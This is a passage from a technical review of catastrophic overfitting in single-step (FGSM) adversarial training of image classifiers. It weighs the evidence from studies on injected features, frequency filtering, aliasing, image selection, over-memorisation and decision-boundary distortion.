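This is strong evidence that the pattern must overlap with the photographs to cause the collapse, and that being present and easy to learn is not enough, since the pattern is at least as easy to learn in the projected data. The overlap may not need to be large, because random patterns also caused the collapse, and they resemble photographs much less than low-frequency waves do.

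At ε = 8/255, FGSM training collapses on the original photographs even without the pattern, but it did not collapse on the projected ones. The projection therefore seems to have removed a cause of collapse that was already in the photographs. It removes at most ten of an image's 3,072 dimensions, but these are low-frequency directions, and low frequencies make up much of a natural photograph. This complicates the interpretation, because the control removes some of the photograph's own content as well as its overlap with the pattern. A comparison that removes ten unrelated directions would help to separate the two effects.

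Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the induced collapse to the interaction between the features. The experiment supports this for the patterns they used, but the result at 8/255 does not rule out that simplifying the photographs provided some of the protection.

### How much does the network still encode?

If the network becomes more curved because it is learning to use the photographs, the two changes should happen together. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. They trained logistic regression models to classify the original CIFAR-10 images using the second-to-last layer's output in networks trained on injected images. The probe's accuracy indicates how much usable information about the photographs the network has extracted, whether or not its final layer uses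 it.

Under PGD training, probe accuracy grew steadily, closely tracking the curvature. Under FGSM training, it grew at the same rate until the collapse and then declined. In networks trained on the projected images, where β = 8/255 is enough for robustness, probe accuracy stayed low throughout.

So the networks with low curvature had also learned little about the photographs. This fits the idea that extracting the more complex features requires non-linearity. But the probes show only a correlation. A third factor, such as the difficulty of the training task, could raise both the curvature and how much the networks learn about the photographs.

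After the collapse, probe accuracy fell but curvature stayed at its new high level. By then, the network was using the photographs less, so it did not need high curvature to extract information from them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that curvature instead served to keep FGSM ineffective. If the surface became flatter, FGSM would again find damaging perturbations and the training loss would rise, so gradient descent would not push the network in that direction. This would explain why robustness rarely comes back by itself.

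The probe results only partly support the claim that the collapsed network "forgets" the photographs. The plotted accuracies lie roughly between 50% and 70%, far above guessing, and they declined gradually after the collapse, whereas the network's own predictions stopped depending on the photographs much more abruptly. Some information about the photographs was evidently still in the network when the final layer stopped using it. However, even the networks trained on projected images had probe accuracies towards the lower end of that range, so 50% does not imply that a network has learned much about photographs.

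### How does FGSM stop working?

The perturbations give more direct evidence about the attack, because the patterns are visually distinctive enough to show whether an attack targets them. Before the collapse, FGSM perturbations looked like the patterns, with some noise from the photographs. An effective attack on a network that relies partly on the patterns should look like this, because weakening the correct class's pattern or adding another class's pattern is a good way to cause a mistake.

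After the collapse, the FGSM perturbations no longer resembled the planted patterns. They looked like noise and had shifted to high frequencies, while the patterns were low-frequency. The network also relied on the patterns more than before, so FGSM was no longer attacking the feature that determined the network's answers. Under PGD training, perturbations from early and late in training looked much alike and kept targeting the patterns.

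The explanation predicts this change if high curvature makes the gradient at an image a poor guide to the loss further away. The noise-like perturbations might also have another role in training, such as giving the network the correct label, but we can't tell from the images alone.

PGD still made the collapsed network misclassify every test image, but its perturbations no longer pointed towards the patterns either. This does not fit a simple version of the feature account. If the network's only weakness were its reliance on a fragile pattern, a strong attack should target that pattern. PGD succeeded in other directions, so the highly curved surface seems to have introduced weaknesses of its own. The pattern may explain how the network collapsed better than it explains what an attack exploits afterwards.

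### The causal chain and the evidence for each link

The full explanation has three links. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the first two by changing the data or the training, but the evidence for the third is mainly that the events occurred at the same time.

| Link | Tested by intervention | Inferred from timing or correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. To become robust, the network combines the easy pattern with harder features of the photographs. | Yes. Adding an attack to training made the network use the photographs, and changing β changed which features it used. | |
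| 2. Combining these features makes the loss more non-linear. | Partly. Projecting the photographs away from the patterns kept curvature low and prevented the collapse. | Probe accuracy and curvature rose together. |
| 3. High non-linearity makes FGSM ineffective, and the network then drops the harder features. | Not as a sequence. | Curvature, accuracy against FGSM, the perturbations and feature use all changed around the same epoch. |

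For the second link, the intervention changed the overlap between the features, not the way the network combined them. The probes make it more plausible that the combining itself causes the curvature, but this is still an inference.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign runs on ordinary images support part of the third link, since they suggest that the collapse requires non-linearity. They do not establish the proposed order, in which curvature first makes FGSM fail and the network then returns to the easy feature. The order could also be reversed, with the network first relying more on the pattern. Curvature might then increase sharply because relying on the pattern lowers the training loss only where FGSM fails.

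We can't tell which of these orders is correct from the rise in curvature before the collapse, because the same rise occurs under PGD training without any collapse. Measuring once per epoch is too coarse to help, and in Pan's FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10, such measurements did not consistently reveal the collapse in advance. Pan therefore saved the weights every 100 batches. Doing the same on the injected data, and measuring curvature and feature use at each save, could show which changes first. A stronger test would hold curvature down just before the collapse, leave the images unchanged, and check whether the network continues to use the photographs.

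## Does the feature account hold for ordinary images?

The feature account holds only partly for ordinary images. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images prevents catastrophic overfitting at ε = 8/255 but not at 16/255. The result at 8/255 shows that something in unmodified photographs contributes to the collapse. Other studies have identified images and features that behave differently around the collapse, but they don't establish whether those images or features cause it.

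The injection experiments may not generalise to ordinary images, because natural features are less regular than the planted patterns. In the discussion of their journal version, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues nevertheless call features "the most likely cause of CO in general", a stronger claim than their title makes. They give several reasons. Different kinds of planted pattern caused CO, under two norms. Curvature changes in the same way on unmodified images as on injected ones. Their theorem proves that some problems require extra non-linear features for robustness. Filtering the images also affects CO, and the usual remedies for CO work on the injected data too.

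The first and third of these reasons don't answer the objection. Varying the pattern shows that its shape matters little, but every version was still added artificially. The theorem doesn't establish whether CIFAR-10 is the kind of problem it describes. The case for applying the feature account to ordinary images therefore depends on the curvature comparison, the remedies and the filtering.

### Do planted and natural collapses look alike?

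On unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, curvature rose at nearly the same rate under FGSM and PGD training in the first epochs. It then levelled off under PGD but rose very sharply under FGSM, at the same time as accuracy against the training attack. The same two phases occurred on the injected data, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that their mechanism may also apply to natural images.

This is weak evidence for features in particular, because curvature could follow the same course whatever made it start rising. Removing the overlap between features stopped the rise on the injected data, but this intervention has no equivalent for unmodified photographs.

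The evidence from remedies has a similar weakness. GradAlign and N-FGSM both prevented the collapse on the injected data, though some pattern strengths needed stronger settings than others, and curvature fell as the settings became stronger. But GradAlign acts directly on the shape of the loss surface, so it should work on any collapse that depends on high curvature, whether or not features caused the curvature.

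Collapse on injected data can also be harder to detect with PGD than ordinary collapse. On injected ImageNet-100, with ε = 4/255, 50-step PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, but the networks were not robust to AutoAttack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues knew of no ordinary collapse like this; ten PGD steps are normally enough to break a collapsed network. They suggest that the injected feature produces a stronger form of CO, in which the curvature that makes FGSM fail also hinders PGD. On their other datasets, PGD and AutoAttack gave consistent results.

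### Removing fine detail from the images

The filtering experiment is a better test because it adds nothing to the photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied the discrete cosine transform to each CIFAR-10 image, which gives a 32 × 32 grid of coefficients for each colour channel, with the lowest frequencies in the upper left corner. A filter of bandwidth W keeps the W × W coefficients in that corner and sets the others to zero. A bandwidth of 32 leaves the image unchanged, and a bandwidth of 16 keeps a quarter of the coefficients. Lowering the bandwidth first removes fine texture and the sharpness of edges.

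The researchers had reason to suspect high frequencies because some of them had previously found many non-robust features there in CIFAR-10. They had traced these features to how the dataset's creators shrank the photographs to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Training attack | ε | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, filtered | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
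| FGSM | 8/255 | 85.6% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 80.9% | 80.3% | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 76.3% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 68.0% | 66.9% | 29.2% | 28.4% |

At 8/255, filtering brought FGSM training from no robustness to within three points of PGD training on the same images. Removing only a few of the highest frequencies was enough. At 16/255, FGSM training collapsed at every bandwidth tested. PGD training on the filtered images reached 28.4% at that budget, so the images still contained enough information for a robust classifier.

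The result at 8/255 is the best evidence that features of ordinary images matter, but it doesn't single out high frequencies as the cause. A nearly opposite change to the photographs, projecting out ten low-frequency directions as in the earlier control experiment, also prevented the collapse at this budget.

One possible reason is that 8/255 is only just above the budget at which collapse begins. FGSM training on the original images is stable at 6/255 in this setup, so a change that raises the threshold slightly would prevent the collapse at 8/255. Many ways of simplifying photographs might raise it that much. Runs at budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 would show how far each kind of filtering moves the threshold.

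### Aliasing inside the network

The idea of filtering came from Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022). In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, they look for the problem in the network rather than in the images. An image network repeatedly halves the resolution of its feature maps, the grids of numbers that one layer passes to the next. It often does this by discarding every second value, which turns a row of 1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, 1. The fastest possible oscillation then looks like a constant.

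Aliasing, in which high frequencies appear as low ones, occurs whenever a signal contains frequencies above half the rate at which the network samples it. A faint pixel-level disturbance can then reach later layers as a change across the whole image.

Grabinski and colleagues observed that aliasing increased when FGSM training collapsed. To test whether the aliasing mattered, they replaced the network's downsampling steps with FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling, which computes the Fourier transform of the feature map, removes all frequencies that the smaller grid cannot represent, and transforms the result back. They trained a PreActResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 to compare FLC pooling with other pooling methods that reduce aliasing.

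| Downsampling | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.81% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Standard, with early stopping | 82.88% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
| Blurring before downsampling | 86.24% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| Adaptive blurring | 90.35% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

With a larger WideResNet, FLC pooling reached 38.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the blurring and wavelet methods all scored 0.00%. On CIFAR-100, even networks with standard downsampling did not collapse, so those runs could not test the explanation.

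FLC pooling helps by keeping FGSM training from collapsing. It doesn't make a network robust without adversarial training. In that setting, it raised accuracy under PGD at the tiny budget of 1/255 only from 7.15% to 10.00%.

Grabinski and colleagues attribute blurring's failure to the aliasing that remains after it. The image filter fits this explanation less well. It prevented the collapse at the same budget while leaving the network's ordinary downsampling in place, so removing all aliasing is not necessary. FLC pooling also removes fine detail each time it lowers the resolution, which makes high-frequency features harder to use. The aliasing and feature explanations are therefore difficult to separate with these experiments.

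They also have the same limit. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with FLC pooling under their own protocol, robust accuracy was 45.9% at ε = 8/255 and 0.0% at ε = 16/255. The original paper did not report a run at ε = 16/255.

### Why does filtering fail at the larger budget?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conjecture that some features left in the filtered images are robust at 8/255 but not at 16/255. For example, an attack of size 8/255 could only weaken a low-frequency pattern of strength 12/255 to 4/255, but an attack of size 16/255 could reverse it. The filter does not remove such a pattern, so it would remain as a feature that is easy to learn but fragile.

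The conjecture agrees with the finding that random patterns can also induce CO, which suggests that no particular frequency band is responsible. However, the conjecture was not tested. It would explain the failure at every bandwidth, but the same failure would occur if large budgets made the loss surface too curved for FGSM, regardless of the features in the data.

To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to find features whose robustness ends between the two budgets, remove them, and train again at 16/255. Until somebody can do this, a collapse that persists after one set of features is removed won't refute the feature account, because its supporters can attribute the collapse to the features that remain.

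### Which photographs cause the collapse?

Another way to study natural data is to change which photographs the network sees, leaving the photographs themselves unaltered. Huang, Fan and colleagues did this in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) using the norm of the input gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in an image.

They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with RS-FGSM, using ε = 8/255 and a step size of 10/255, settings at which training does not collapse. For each image, they averaged the gradient norm at the random starting point over all epochs. They then ranked the images by this average and trained new networks on either the lowest or the highest 20%, 30% or 40%. All networks received the same number of training iterations, and the classes were nearly balanced in every tenth of the ranking.

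At a step of 10/255, none of the subsets caused a collapse. As the step grew longer, the subsets with large norms caused a collapse first, and those with small norms were less likely to cause one. Huang and colleagues also examined the loss surface during a collapse on the full dataset, with a step of 14/255. The surface distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest norms, where the loss was highest in the middle of the perturbation budget rather than at its edge. It was less distorted around the 10% with the smallest norms.

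They attribute this to the images' sensitivity. If the loss changes quickly around an image, the network may lower the loss only at the points FGSM reaches, near the edge of the perturbation budget, and the loss may rise between the image and those points.

A second experiment supports the explanation. Huang and colleagues gave each image its own step size, shorter if its gradient norm was large and longer if it was small. A WideResNet trained this way did not overfit catastrophically, although its average step of 10.8/255 was longer than the 8/255 used in the RS-FGSM run they compared it with. Which images receive the long steps therefore matters more than the average step length.

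These results come from interventions, not just from watching a run collapse, and they show that ordinary images differ in how readily they lead to CO. But the gradient norm depends on the network as well as the image, and under the usual cross-entropy loss it is close to zero for an image that the network already classifies with near certainty. A large norm may mean that an image has fragile features, or only that it is hard to classify, and the subset results don't distinguish between the two.

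### Images the network becomes sure of

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, studied training images that a network suddenly classifies with high confidence. They call this over-memorisation if the network also retains the images after they are removed from the training set. They first described it in standard training, where removing such images raised the loss on them by only about 0.01. In that setting, they could separate images that had always been easy from those that became easy when overfitting began. Removing only the images that became easy later lowered the test error from 4.84% to 4.42%, while removing only those that had always been easy raised it to 5.57%.

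In RS-FGSM training at ε = 8/255, the share of high-confidence images jumped at the collapse, both among the perturbed images and among the originals, which the network never saw in training. When Lin and colleagues sorted both sets by loss, the high-confidence groups overlapped by about 90%.

The jump alone doesn't show that memorisation causes CO. Once FGSM stops working, the training loss falls on many images at once, whatever made FGSM fail. The large overlap is also consistent with an attack that no longer does much damage.

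Lin and colleagues therefore intervened halfway through training. From then on, they checked the loss on each unmodified image and either skipped those with a loss below a fixed threshold or altered them repeatedly to make them harder. They made the alterations with AugMix and RandAugment, two standard data augmentation methods, and compared this with applying the same methods in the ordinary way. The table gives results at the end of training.

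| Treatment | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Low-loss images removed | 47.09% | 17.10% | 12.68% | 7.65% |
| Ordinary AugMix | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Repeated AugMix on low-loss images | 45.15% | 41.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary RandAugment | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
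| Repeated RandAugment on low-loss images | 50.10% | 42.53% | 27.44% | 21.38% |

Both treatments prevented a complete collapse on CIFAR-10. AugMix failed on CIFAR-100, and Lin and colleagues suggest its alterations may have been too weak. Removing images gave much less robustness than PGD-20 indicated, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30 points lower under AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues attribute this to useful information lost with the removed images.

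The loss thresholds, 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, make the results harder to interpret. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so a loss below 2.0 means a probability above 13.5%, and a loss below 4.6 means one above 1.0%. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The rule therefore removed almost every image on which the network did better than guessing, not just a small group of memorised ones. It may have worked by keeping the network from becoming confident about any image. In single-step training, the rule removed images that had always been easy along with those that had suddenly become easy, so the experiment could not repeat the more informative comparison from standard training.

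The findings may be compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, even though that group found that images with large gradient norms, which are often the harder ones, lead to collapse. Huang and colleagues ranked the images in a run that stayed robust, while Lin and colleagues measured confidence as training went on, so the images that are hard before a collapse could be the ones that suddenly become easy during it. One could test this by ranking the images in a stable run and then checking which of them a collapsing network starts to classify with high confidence.

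### Do networks forget features that classes share?

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* examines features instead of images. A cross-class feature is one that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It can't distinguish a car from a truck, but it helps to distinguish both from a cat. The study measures how much a network uses such features from its last two stages. If g(x)ⱼ is the activation of internal feature j for an image x, and W[i, j] is the weight that connects this feature to class i, the attribution vector for class i is

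$$A_i(x) = \big(g(x)_1 W[i,1],\, \ldots,\, g(x)_n W[i,n]\big)$$

Each entry is the amount that one feature adds to the score of class i. The researchers computed these vectors on adversarial examples from the test set and averaged them within each class. They then compared every pair of classes by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and added up the positive values:

$$C[i,j] = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}, \qquad \text{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C[i,j],\, 0)$$

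CAS stands for class attribution similarity. Suppose a network has three features: wheels, a cargo bed and a low roof. If the vector for cars is (4, 0, 3) and the vector for trucks is (4, 3, 0), their cosine is 16/25 = 0.64. If the network stops using wheels, the vectors become (0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 0), and the cosine is 0. CAS is a sum with one term for each ordered pair of different classes, and each term is at most 1. With ten classes, the sum has 90 terms, so CAS can be at most 90.

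In single-step training on CIFAR-10, CAS was higher at the most robust checkpoint than at epoch 10, and fell to 2.1 after the collapse. The paper concludes that forgetting cross-class features is an underlying mechanism of catastrophic overfitting. The drop also fits the planted-feature experiments, where each pattern belonged to only one class and the collapsed network relied on those patterns.

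However, the study did not intervene on cross-class features in single-step training, so the fall in CAS could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. The way CAS is measured makes this more likely. It uses adversarial examples, and after the collapse the network misclassifies almost all of them. The features that drive its scores on these inputs may then have little in common with those it uses on clean images, whether or not it has forgotten cross-class features.

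The study's own results for PGD training at ε = 8/255 also count against the idea that forgetting alone is enough to cause catastrophic overfitting. CAS fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. A network can evidently lose much of its reliance on shared features without collapsing, although a CAS as low as 2.1 might have a different effect.

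The paper's explanation of why networks forget features applies to both PGD and FGSM training. A feature that cars share with trucks raises the "truck" score for a picture of a car, which increases the loss when the label allows only one correct class. Networks trained with softer labels, which give some weight to similar classes, keep more of these features under PGD training. But if single-class labels discourage shared features equally under PGD and FGSM training, this effect can't explain why only FGSM training collapses. The forgetting is therefore more likely to follow the collapse than to cause it. FGSM training with softer labels would show whether keeping the features also prevents the collapse.

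## What happens to the decision boundary?

After FGSM training collapses, the network often classifies an image correctly both without a perturbation and with the full-size FGSM perturbation, but misclassifies it with a smaller perturbation in the same direction. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, called this effect decision-boundary distortion and suggested it might cause catastrophic overfitting. Other groups have also seen the distortion, and it led to a remedy that requires little extra computation. It is less clear that distortion explains the collapse, because some networks collapse without it.

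### The distorted interval

The FGSM perturbation and the smaller perturbations in the same direction lie on a line

$$x + k\,\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big), \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

where k = 0 is the original image and k = 1 is the FGSM example. If the loss is close to linear, the full-size perturbation is the most damaging one on this line. A distorted interval is a range of k between 0 and 1 where the network is wrong, although it is right at both ends.

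For a made-up example, let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and suppose that along one such line it is

$$m(k) = 10\,(k-0.3)(k-0.7)$$

The network is wrong wherever the margin is negative, between 0.3ε and 0.7ε. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

| k | Change per pixel at ε = 8/255 | Margin | Loss | Prediction |
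|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 levels | 2.1 | 0.12 | Correct |
| 0.25 | 2 levels | 0.2 | 0.59 | Correct |
| 0.5 | 4 levels | −0.4 | 0.91 | Wrong |
| 0.75 | 6 levels | 0.2 | 0.59 | Correct |
| 1 | 8 levels | 2.1 | 0.12 | Correct |

At the original image, the margin falls at a rate of 10 per unit of k, but it turns around at k = 0.5 and returns to 2.1 at full size. If it had kept falling at the initial rate, it would have reached −7.9, a confident mistake. The FGSM direction contains adversarial examples, but the full-size step goes past them.

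Training at full size does not target the mistake either, because the objective includes this image's loss only at k = 1, where it is already low, and not the loss of 0.91 in the middle. A weight update may still change the prediction in the middle, because the same weights determine the output everywhere, but nothing steers that change towards the correct answer.

PGD finds the mistake because it recomputes the gradient after each step. With steps of 2/255, a quarter of this budget, the first step reaches k = 0.25. The loss is still rising there, so the second step continues to k = 0.5, where the network is wrong. On a real image, PGD can also leave the line.

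### Measuring distortion during training

Kim and colleagues measured how common distorted intervals are. Let S_N be the set of images that the network classifies correctly at both k = 0 and k = 1, and S_D the set of images that it gets wrong for at least one k strictly between them. The distortion is

$$d = \frac{|S_D \cap S_N|}{|S_N|}$$

It is the share of images classified correctly at both ends of the line that are misclassified somewhere in between. They estimated it by testing 100 points along the line for each image.

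In one experiment, a PreActResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs using RS-FGSM, with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 10/255. Decision-boundary distortion first appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy against seven-step PGD fell sharply. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and robustness returned. The network then lost its robustness again and did not regain it, and distortion was high. The paper plots the share of distorted images over time but does not state the values. Two networks trained with multi-step attacks had zero distortion throughout.

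The recovery strengthens the evidence for a link between distortion and robustness, because the two changed together in both directions within one run. It also shows that training near the full budget can undo the distortion, though Kim and colleagues do not explain why it did so here.

They also followed the final collapse batch by batch. After batch 240 of epoch 71, PGD accuracy fell while FGSM accuracy and distortion rose. The average PGD perturbation shrank, as expected if mistakes now lay well inside the budget, and the squared norm of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier level. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found a similar change with a different multi-step attack. Its perturbations shrank as FGSM training collapsed but stayed large when the model was trained with that attack instead.

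The measure d leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation, but FGSM corrected most of these in the collapsed networks. On the CIFAR-10 test set, these networks had 84.5% clean accuracy and 95.1% accuracy under FGSM. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the correctly classified images, accuracy was 84.4%, so FGSM caused almost no new mistakes. The other 10.7 points of accuracy under FGSM came from images that the networks got right only after the attack, about two thirds of their original mistakes. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) also reports that FGSM moves most misclassified images to their true class after the collapse.

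A bent boundary alone does not explain why the network predicts the correct label again when the perturbation reaches full size. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that, near full size, a perturbation computed for some other label makes the network predict that label. The network may therefore be responding to the perturbation itself.

### Training on the smallest mistake

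If the trouble is that training skips the middle of the line, the obvious remedy is to look there. For each image, Kim and colleagues compute a single-step perturbation δ as in RS-FGSM and divide it into c equal parts. They run the network on the resulting points, called checkpoints:

$$x + \tfrac{1}{c}\delta,\;\; x + \tfrac{2}{c}\delta,\;\; \ldots,\;\; x + \delta$$

The network then trains on the smallest perturbation that fools it. If the network gets the original image wrong, it trains on that image. If it gets every checkpoint right, it trains on the full perturbation. In the example above, three checkpoints would place the training point at k = 1/3, just inside the distorted interval. With so few checkpoints, the method can miss an interval that falls between two of them.

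Checking a point requires only a forward pass, without another gradient computation, so it takes little extra compute. The table gives results on the CIFAR-10 test set after 200 epochs at ε = 8/255. PGD-50 uses 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| Two checkpoints | 86.8% | 32.5% | 30.9% | 3.5 hours |
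| Three checkpoints | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 hours |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

The remedy kept distortion at zero until the end of training and prevented the collapse. Accuracy against seven-step PGD was nearly 100% on the training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new images. The remedy also prevented the collapse on Tiny ImageNet, though PGD-50 accuracy was only 7.8%, below the 10.3% for two-step PGD training.

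The remedy's loss of robustness is clearer when RS-FGSM does not collapse. In 30-epoch runs with a cyclic learning rate, RS-FGSM reached 45.5% accuracy against PGD-50. The remedy reached 39.1% with two checkpoints and 37.8% with three, though its clean accuracy was four to five points higher. This is probably because it trains on smaller perturbations. Their average size did not reach the full budget in these short runs, and training for 60 epochs recovered less than two points.

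The remedy could also work only because its perturbations are smaller, since they start small and grow as the network improves. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained another network with RS-FGSM and set its budget in each epoch to the remedy's average perturbation size. That network still collapsed, so gradually increasing the average size is not enough, and choosing the size separately for each image matters.

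### Can a network collapse without distortion?

To examine the boundary, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli plotted slices of the input space that contain the FGSM direction and the direction of the smallest perturbation found by DeepFool. DeepFool is an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest boundary and moves the input just past it. In a network trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255, a new boundary appeared along the FGSM direction after the collapse. Accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full perturbation length and rose from there. The original images were also much closer to a boundary than before the collapse.

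The order of events in their batch-by-batch measurements fits Kim and colleagues' explanation less well. They resumed training from one epoch before the collapse and used the FGSM direction at 20%, 60% and 100% of its length.

| Batches | Accuracy against PGD-10 | Perturbations along the FGSM direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | The network is robust | Large ones do more damage than small ones |
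| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | All three lengths lose their effect |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Small ones do more damage than large ones |

By the end of the second stage, PGD could fool the network, but FGSM perturbations did little damage at any of the three lengths. The damaging perturbations must mostly have been elsewhere, and the distorted pattern appeared only later. But in Kim and colleagues' run, distortion rose as soon as PGD accuracy fell. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, because testing 100 points per image can detect narrow intervals in a few images that average accuracy at three lengths would miss. Applying the 100-point test to weights saved during the second stage would show whether such intervals were already there.

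Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found a collapse without a distorted interval when they trained a network with a single DeepFool step, whose length varies with the estimated distance to the boundary. At ε = 8/255, PGD accuracy began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. Yet no new boundary appeared along the attack direction, and larger perturbations still did more damage than smaller ones. The DeepFool step failed because its perturbations had become too short.

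Zero distortion does not guarantee robustness after FGSM-type training either. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues describe a GradAlign run on Tiny ImageNet that collapsed at epoch 67 with a distorted boundary. By epoch 89, distortion had returned to 0%, but PGD accuracy was still close to zero. This is possible because d excludes images that the full-size perturbation already fools and mistakes that are not on the FGSM line.

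Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, prevented the collapse in another way, by penalising the gap between the actual loss at a perturbed image and the loss predicted by the tangent plane. Their plots of the decision boundary show a distorted interval in an FGSM-trained network but none in a network trained with the penalty. This fits the idea that distortion requires a curved loss surface, but the plots do not show whether the distortion or the curvature comes first.

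### Does distortion explain the collapse or only describe it?

One objection is that distortion mostly restates what catastrophic overfitting means. Any network that resists FGSM but not PGD must make mistakes elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Distortion means that some of those mistakes also lie along the FGSM direction, but it does not explain what caused them. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli concluded that the cause of the collapse needed more study. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) still considered the trigger of the rapid distortion unclear. They looked for it in training examples whose loss falls under attack, a few of which appear before the collapse.

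Kim and colleagues propose that the distortion occurs because single-step training always uses perturbations of a fixed size. But the size is fixed from the first batch, so this alone cannot explain why the collapse happens at epoch 22, or why it does not happen at all with small perturbation budgets. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs with a fixed FGSM step of 5/255 and kept 36.4% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. With a step of 6/255, robust accuracy was 0.1%.

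Kim and colleagues also argue that the problem is the size of the perturbation, not its direction. Another experiment by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli counts against this. They took RS-FGSM perturbations made with a step of 6/255, which point partly in a random direction, and scaled them to the Euclidean length of full FGSM perturbations. Training did not collapse, although plain FGSM training at that length did.

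Still, the diagnosis adds to the definition of the collapse. It provides a measurement that can be made on each image, and it suggested where to place the training points. It led to the correct prediction that training on misclassified points inside the perturbation budget would prevent the collapse.

The remedy's success is weaker evidence about the cause, because the remedy changes more than the treatment of distorted intervals. It also trains on original images that the network misclassifies, and it gives different images perturbations of different sizes. Huang and colleagues prevented the collapse by varying the step size according to the gradient norm, without searching for distorted intervals. The control with a matched average perturbation size does not separate these effects, since it gave every image the same budget. A stricter control would shuffle the remedy's perturbation sizes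 among the images in each batch. If training then collapsed, the remedy's protection would come from finding the network's mistake on each image.

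## Do abnormal adversarial examples drive the collapse?

Abnormal adversarial examples probably speed up the collapse, but there is little evidence that they start it. An abnormal adversarial example (AAE) is a training example whose loss falls under the training attack, which is meant to raise it. In their paper on eliminating catastrophic overfitting (separate from the over-memorisation study, also first-authored by Lin), Lin and colleagues found a few AAEs before the collapse and many more during it. They proposed a vicious circle in which a distorted network produces AAEs, trains on them, and becomes more distorted.

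### When the attack lowers the loss

Let x + η be the random starting point in RS-FGSM and δ the gradient-sign step. The perturbed image is an AAE if the loss was higher before the step than after it:

$$L(f_\theta(x+\eta),\, y) > L(f_\theta(x+\eta+\delta),\, y), \qquad \delta = \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),\, y)\big)$$

Suppose the loss is 0.9 at the random starting point and 0.4 after the attack step. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so p rises from 41% to 67%. This adversarial example is abnormal because the attack has made the network more confident in the right answer. If the loss had risen from 0.9 to 1.5 instead, the example would be normal.

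An AAE is defined by comparing losses rather than predictions, so the network may classify it correctly or incorrectly before or after the step, whereas a distorted interval requires a mistake partway along the step. An AAE does require a curved loss surface, because the step follows the gradient, so the loss rises at first and must then fall below its starting value.

Finding AAEs takes almost no extra computation. RS-FGSM already runs the network at x + η to get the gradient and at x + η + δ to train on the result, so both losses are available.

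### What happens to these examples during a collapse?

Lin and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RS-FGSM at ε = 16/255, twice the usual budget. Robustness collapsed at epoch 9 of 30, but a few abnormal adversarial examples (AAEs) had already appeared in earlier epochs. In their plots from epoch 8, the loss surface was less linear around the AAEs than around normal adversarial examples.

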